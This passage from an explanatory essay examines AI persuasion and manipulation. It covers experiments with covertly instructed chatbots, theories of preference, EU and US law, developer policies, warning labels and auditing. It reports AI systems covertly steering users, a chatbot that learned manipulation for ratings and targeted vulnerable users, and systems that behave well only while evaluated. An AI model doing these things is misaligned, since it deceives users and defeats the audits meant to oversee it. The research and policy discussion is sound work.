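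They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their support for a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or compared two food supplements. About a third of them then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with the AI, which had covert instructions to argue for one side. It also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent information.

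The researchers then asked for people's views again. Among participants who had started out on the opposite side from the cards or the AI, the following shares switched:

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI told to persuade | AI told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and policy, both versions of the AI did clearly better than the cards, and the small differences between the two versions could have been due to chance. In health, only the version with manipulative tactics did better than the cards. The cards were themselves one-sided, so these comparisons understate the AI's effect relative to no persuasion.

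The comparison also explains part of the weak result in health. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, and they persuaded more people than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

Some of the changes also affected what participants did. In finance, participants received a small bonus that they could keep or stake on the investment strategy they had just chosen. About 52% of those who had read the cards staked some of it, compared with 60% to 62% of those who had talked to the AI. The share willing to sign a petition on the policy rose from 34% to about 40%. The AI had no detectable effect on donations to a campaign group or on what people did about the supplements. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly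 every measure, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one appeared in 8.8% of replies when the AI was told only to persuade, and in 30.3% when it was told to manipulate. This more than threefold increase therefore made little or no difference to how many people changed their minds about a policy. The tactics did sometimes help, as the health result shows, and in finance the manipulative version was better at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way. But how often an AI uses such tactics doesn't reliably predict how many people it will win over.

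People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the outcomes. For example, the AI may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain. The model that searched for the tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched other human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts and lay people agreed no more often than by chance. People who disagree about what manipulation is will also disagree about whether a particular sentence is an example of it.

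The choice of definition also matters in the finance experiment, where people thought they were trying out an investment platform and the AI did not reveal that it had a side. Susser and colleagues would call both versions manipulative because of that hidden purpose, even in conversations where the AI used none of the eight tactics and a search for guilt trips or scare stories would have found nothing.

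### Which preferences count

The finance experiment had no correct answer, so it cannot show whether people who moved to the risky fund were worse off. We also cannot judge this by what they wanted, because their preferences changed between the start and end of the conversation.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two reasons for thinking manipulation wrong. The first is that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, whatever they end up wanting. The second concerns their welfare, because manipulators displace people's own choices, and people usually know best what is good for them. Only the second reason requires us to know which of a person's preferences to respect once someone has changed them.

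Stigler and Becker's theory of stable tastes would remove the problem. On their view, the investors still want what they always wanted, such as wealth and security, and only their beliefs about how to get it have changed. Stigler and Becker explain even acquired tastes without a change in underlying wants. Someone who listens to a lot of music learns to hear more in it, so each hour produces more appreciation, and they listen more because each unit of appreciation takes less time. If an hour used to yield 2 units and now yields 5, the time needed for each unit has fallen from 30 minutes to 12. In harmful addiction, by contrast, past use reduces the pleasure that a given dose produces.

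If they are right, the underlying tastes provide a fixed standard, and influence can harm people only by misleading them or by damaging their capacity for enjoyment. But nobody can observe those tastes. A recommender that turns a cooking enthusiast into an angry follower of politics has either changed the user's underlying tastes or taught the user to get more satisfaction from politics. The clicks would look the same in both cases, so we cannot use the theory to tell whether the recommender did the user any good.

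In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method for judging which options are better for a person from the choices themselves, without relying on hidden tastes. They record each choice along with the conditions in which the person made it, such as which option was the default. One option counts as unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the other when both are available. Before making these comparisons, they discard choices as suspect if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their best-known example, an American visitor to London looks left, steps into the road, and is hit by a car coming from the right. The choice to step out doesn't show that the visitor preferred the accident, because the visitor was looking the wrong way.

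Suppose a customer can buy a front seat for $115 or a seat further back for $100, including fees. The customer takes the cheaper seat when the site shows full prices, but takes the front seat when the site hides the fees until checkout. If we count both choices, neither seat is unambiguously better for the customer. But in click records like StubHub's, many buyers left when they discovered the fee, which is evidence that people did not know the full price when they chose. If we discard the choice made with hidden fees, the cheaper seat is better for this customer.

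The method helps much less when people understand their options. Someone who keeps a mug when given a mug, and keeps chocolate when given chocolate, has not misread anything, so there is no mistaken choice to discard and the method can't establish which gift they prefer. The recommender's user also understood the cooking videos they chose before and understands the political ones they choose now. Calling the later choices suspect because a machine cultivated the taste for them would assume that the machine's influence was illegitimate, which is what we wanted the method to determine.

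Thaler and Sunstein's standard in *Nudge* is that an influence should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This works when people already have a clear goal, as when a driver wants directions, or when they want help with self-control. In a 2018 reply to Sugden, Sunstein conceded that the standard may give no single answer when the influence itself shapes the later judgement. For example, a worker enrolled in a pension may be glad of the savings, but might have been equally glad of the extra spending money if left out, so both outcomes meet the standard.

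A persuader skilled enough to change people's tastes could therefore pass the test by producing satisfied customers. In the interview with Sunstein, Greg Forster of the American Academy of Sciences and Letters asks whether anybody reads *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society kept content by drugs and conditioning, and wants to sign up. Presumably few readers do, but most of Huxley's characters would say they were happy. The standard has no rule for deciding which group's judgment counts.

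People can also regret a choice that nobody tricked them into. Sunstein describes research in which students wanted something like $50 or $100 to give up social media for a month, but would pay to have everyone in their group give it up together. These answers are consistent because leaving alone is different from leaving with one's friends. Each student chooses sensibly, yet many wish the product did not exist. Their decisions to stay are therefore poor evidence that the product makes them better off, and discarding mistaken choices would not reveal this, because the students made no mistake.

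### Whether there is an unmanipulated self

A more basic objection is that these methods assume something that doesn't exist, a self with its own preferences underneath all the influences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised it in 2016 against economists who treat biases as errors that hide a person's true preferences. They imagined a diner with perfect information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control, who might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. The diner has made no error, so removing errors wouldn't guarantee consistent preferences.

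Susser and colleagues agree that no one chooses free of influence. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say that people are at most part authors of their own lives. Even the random recommendations that Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline in their simulations are a form of influence.

The objection shows that manipulation can't be measured by how far someone has moved from an original self. Some influences are still worse than others, because people can judge the process as well as the outcome. The philosopher Allen Wood describes manipulation as disrupting the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about them clearly. Someone who came to love jazz through a friend's records can learn everything about how it happened and still be happy with it, but an investor who discovers that a friendly adviser had secret instructions may be unhappy even if the investment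 did well.

Whether a person endorses an influence is an imperfect test of manipulation, because a thorough enough manipulator could shape the endorsement too. Asking people in advance gives some protection. Someone who sets a limit on tomorrow's screen time, or asks a recommender never to show them gambling, decides before the influence can affect their judgment. But earlier preferences shouldn't always override later ones, since people can benefit from being talked out of a prejudice.

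We can use much of the evidence on manipulation without solving this problem. We can object to hidden fees or false claims if we know only that people choose differently once they have the facts. The hard cases are ones where people know the facts but their wants have changed, as with someone who has used a feed for years. Researchers have measured far less of this kind of change.

Susser and colleagues suggest that we might tolerate more influence over shopping than over politics, where they think autonomy matters more. We also have the fewest settled points from which to judge political influence. The Fox News viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN changed some of their views, then mostly changed them back after returning to Fox. Neither set of opinions was free of influence. But while the viewers remembered what Fox had left out, they knew something relevant that they hadn't known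 before. We can say that without deciding which opinions were really theirs.

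## What laws, warnings and audits can protect

An official who tries to protect people from manipulation may end up choosing for them. The simplest way to avoid this is to regulate the methods of influence, not the choices people make. A regulator can require a ticket website to show full prices without knowing which ticket any customer ought to buy. Such rules are harder to write for persuaders who use true statements or who change what people want.

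### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Its main provision on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
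3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes "significant harm" to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A technique can be "purposeful" even if no human planned it. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because this earns it better ratings in training, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

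Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as a system that sells unnecessary insurance to older people in cognitive decline. Here the authorities need not show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, but they still have to show significant harm. Loneliness and tiredness at the end of the day are not on the list, so cases involving them have to meet the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

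National authorities enforce both provisions and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

The harm requirement leaves much manipulation legal under the AI Act. The harms that count are mainly physical, psychological and financial, and authorities consider how severe they are, how long they last and how many people they affect. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy, much like Calo's doughnut shop. But buying a doughnut, or paying a few euros too much for a pair of shoes, would rarely count as significant harm, so a company could manipulate its customers this way without breaking the Act. A companion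 chatbot that briefly delays a user's goodbye is probably legal too, although one that makes users emotionally dependent may not be.

### A chatbot that covertly argues for a policy

Suppose a company in Europe gave its chatbot hidden instructions like those Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested in America, telling it to argue about basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. The company would be supplying an AI system, and the technique would probably count as manipulative, because the Commission expects lawful persuaders to be open about their system's objectives. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the AI Act's transparency rules for chatbots took effect in August 2026. Those rules require a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, but not to disclose which position it is arguing for.

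It would be harder to show that the chatbot materially distorted people's behaviour. The company's aim to do so can be enough, even if the campaign fails, but a minor influence does not count. A sentence or two of ordinary argument may not appreciably impair anyone's ability to decide.

The case would most likely fail on harm. Someone who changes their mind about basic income has not suffered an injury, an illness or a financial loss. An authority might argue that the policy would cost other people money, but voters and legislators would have to act before anyone lost any. The Commission accepts that manipulation can also harm society, but it still expects the effects on individuals to be significant in every case. A covert campaign could therefore change the result of a referendum without breaking the ban.

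Two other sets of EU rules fit this case better. Since October 2025, paid messages designed to influence elections or legislation have had to carry a label naming their sponsor. This rule might apply if someone paid for the campaign. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists manipulation of large populations among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it.

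Legislators can also avoid the harm requirement by banning a specific practice. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes an addition to Article 5 that prohibits AI systems from making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Authorities can enforce this ban without proving that anyone made a distorted decision. Consumer law often takes the same approach.

### Subscriptions, fees and the Digital Fairness Act

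In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to cancel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this law to sue Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

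The FTC had also written a general "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling any subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before it was to take full effect, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. The FTC began work on a replacement in early 2026. It can still sue individual companies under the 2010 law, as it did Amazon in 2023, but each case takes years.

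Another FTC rule, in force since May 2025, requires sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to show the full price from the start, including all mandatory fees. This bans the kind of late fee that StubHub tested. It does not solve the problem Gabaix and Laibson described, because a hotel can still leave optional extras such as parking out of the advertised price.

The European Commission proposed broader rules on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would prohibit any trader from using an online interface likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would ban some designs outright, let the Commission add to that list, and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* reports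 that the proposal would also make digital contracts easier to cancel. As of early December 2026, the proposal is not law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

The proposal does not require significant harm, so the screens that Luguri and Strahilevitz used to wear people down could be illegal even if each customer lost only a few euros. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also welcome a clause that treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. That clause could extend the law to a companion chatbot's manipulative farewells. They are less sure that the proposal would protect people who shop through AI agents or see personalised prices.

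The proposal would do little about Calo's doughnut shop. In its own impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal restricts such advertising only when it targets minors or uses sensitive data, such as health records. A shop that had learned when a customer tends to give in might not be breaking the rule. The proposal also covers only dealings between traders and consumers, which leaves out most political persuasion.

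### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein would like the law to recognise a right not to be manipulated, by governments as well as companies. But he is wary of enacting the whole right at once, because manipulation is a vague idea and a general ban could cover a lot of ordinary behaviour. Most lies are legal, after all. He suggests starting with particular practices that take people's money or time without their real consent, which he compares to theft.

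This is sensible advice, especially given his definition. A judge could not easily decide whether an advertisement had engaged a customer's reflection "sufficiently", but could check whether a company had charged people who had not agreed to pay. The approach works less well for politics. If a chatbot covertly persuades a voter, the voter may lose neither money nor time, so the comparison with theft does not help much.

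### What AI developers allow

Developers also set their own rules, and several changed in 2025 and 2026. Under OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, persuasion was a danger to measure before releasing a model. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from that list and said it would handle it through other policies. Its usage rules prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they must not steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by emphasising some facts and leaving out others.

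Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure this sort of ability.

Anthropic relaxed its rules on political content in September 2025, replacing a total ban on campaigning and lobbying with a ban on deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. The document treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which resembles Sunstein's test of whether people would feel betrayed if they found out.

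Such instructions can help. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful, for example, made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But the companies write these policies and can change them. The policies are also better suited to stopping customers from misusing a model than to stopping the company that owns it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained program, so anyone can download it and run it without following a usage policy.

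### Warnings and labels

Warnings from someone other than the developer don't depend on the developer's good intentions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and answered again. Before the conversation, randomly selected participants read that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

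The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (plausibly anywhere from 37% to 60%), or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

General trust in generative AI fell by less than a point, which could have been chance. But people distrusted the conversation they were having even though their general trust barely changed, so the warning could still make them distrust accurate advice. The experiments did not test whether warned people would also discount a fair answer, because they only used chatbots that were trying to change people's minds. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future research.

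A warning shown before every conversation might also lose its effect as people stopped reading it. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose. People may defend a political opinion they already hold more readily than a preference between two unfamiliar books.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics as they occur. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half used the new interface, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could open a tagged reply to see the relevant words highlighted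 and an explanation of the tactic and its motive.

Belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the interface and by 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. People who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Their distrust was justified in this case, but Smith and colleagues did not test an honest chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much good advice people would reject if the interface labelled it by mistake.

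Such mistakes would be hard to avoid. The interface identified the chatbot's tactics from a plan the chatbot recorded before writing each reply, and a real manipulator would not share its plan. When Smith and colleagues had another AI model label tactics from the text alone, its labels matched those of human judges hardly more often than chance. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately.

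Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose that 10 replies in every 1,000 are manipulative, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 9 manipulative replies and 99 honest ones, so only one flag in twelve will be correct. Users would either discount a lot of sound advice or learn to ignore the flags and lose the protection.

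### Comparing a chatbot's answers over time

Outsiders could also look for signs that a company has changed what its chatbot tells people. An auditor would write a fixed set of questions, some directly about policies and some only related to them, such as how to cope with losing a job. A program would ask the chatbot each question many times a week, because its answers vary. Raters who did not know the date of an answer would judge which side it favoured and whether it brought up a policy unprompted. If the answers shifted suddenly, and rival chatbots' answers did not, the auditor would have reason to ask the company why.

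Detecting a subtle campaign takes many conversations. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an ordinary chatbot would have done so in 1%, an auditor would need about 600 conversations from before the chatbot was changed and 600 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program could run these conversations cheaply to check one policy. An auditor who tracked hundreds of policies would need more conversations, because some differences would appear by chance.

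This method would miss a slant present from the start. It could also miss a chatbot that treats some users differently, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, because an auditor's new account does not look like a vulnerable person's. The Commission's guidelines mention systems that detect an evaluation and behave well until it ends. Volunteers could help with both problems by sharing their real conversations, though they would give up some privacy. But a change in a chatbot's answers may be an improvement, and people who disagree about a policy will often disagree about which answer is balanced.

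Inspectors with access to the company could check some of this, since hidden instructions exist in writing. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. After Grok's remarks about South Africa, xAI began publishing the chatbot's instructions, so outsiders can compare versions if they trust that the published instructions are the ones in use. However, a company can also slant a model through training, which leaves no instruction for an inspector to find.

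### Objections to these protections

The charge of paternalism applies to some of these measures much more than others. A clearly stated full price, a cancel button and a warning leave every option open, so someone who wants Prime can still buy it. Sugden's defence of markets already excludes deception, so he has no obvious reason to object to rules against it. The AI Act's harm requirement means officials must judge whether a decision was bad for someone, but only in serious cases. Measures against addictive design, which the Digital Fairness Act would also regulate, are the hardest to defend because an official may have to decide how much use is too much. The law could instead require apps to let users set their own limits, as participants did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

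Free speech is a stronger objection, especially to rules about politics. American courts allow governments to ban misleading advertising, but they protect most political speech, including much that is false. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. It is less clear whether the same protection covers what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a companion chatbot, another federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and the parties later settled. Requiring companies to disclose any instruction to promote a policy would restrict speech less than banning the arguments themselves, though American courts sometimes strike down compulsory disclosures too.

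Regulators can also be manipulated. Companies lobby them, and politicians who may have misled voters appoint them. A government with broad power over manipulative chatbots could use it against chatbots that criticise the government, and Montesinos could have used such a power against his critics in Peru. This is a good argument for narrow rules, such as a law about cancel buttons, which are hard to use to silence opponents. Courts can also limit abuses of regulatory power, although the court that struck down the click-to-cancel rule left subscribers with less protection. Audits would be safer if several groups with opposing politics ran them and published their questions and results, because each group would have a reason to expose the others' bias.

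Defenders of markets can reply that the threat of losing customers already discourages firms from manipulating people, but customers can punish only what they notice. The European newspaper did eventually lose subscribers because of automatic renewal. However, revealing fees late did not stop StubHub's buyers from returning, and covert persuasion did not make people use their chatbot less. Even when customers do notice, they may not reward an honest competitor, as the hotel example showed. The threat of losing customers therefore works better against clumsy manipulation, such as Grok's, than against the subtle kind that auditors would also struggle to detect.
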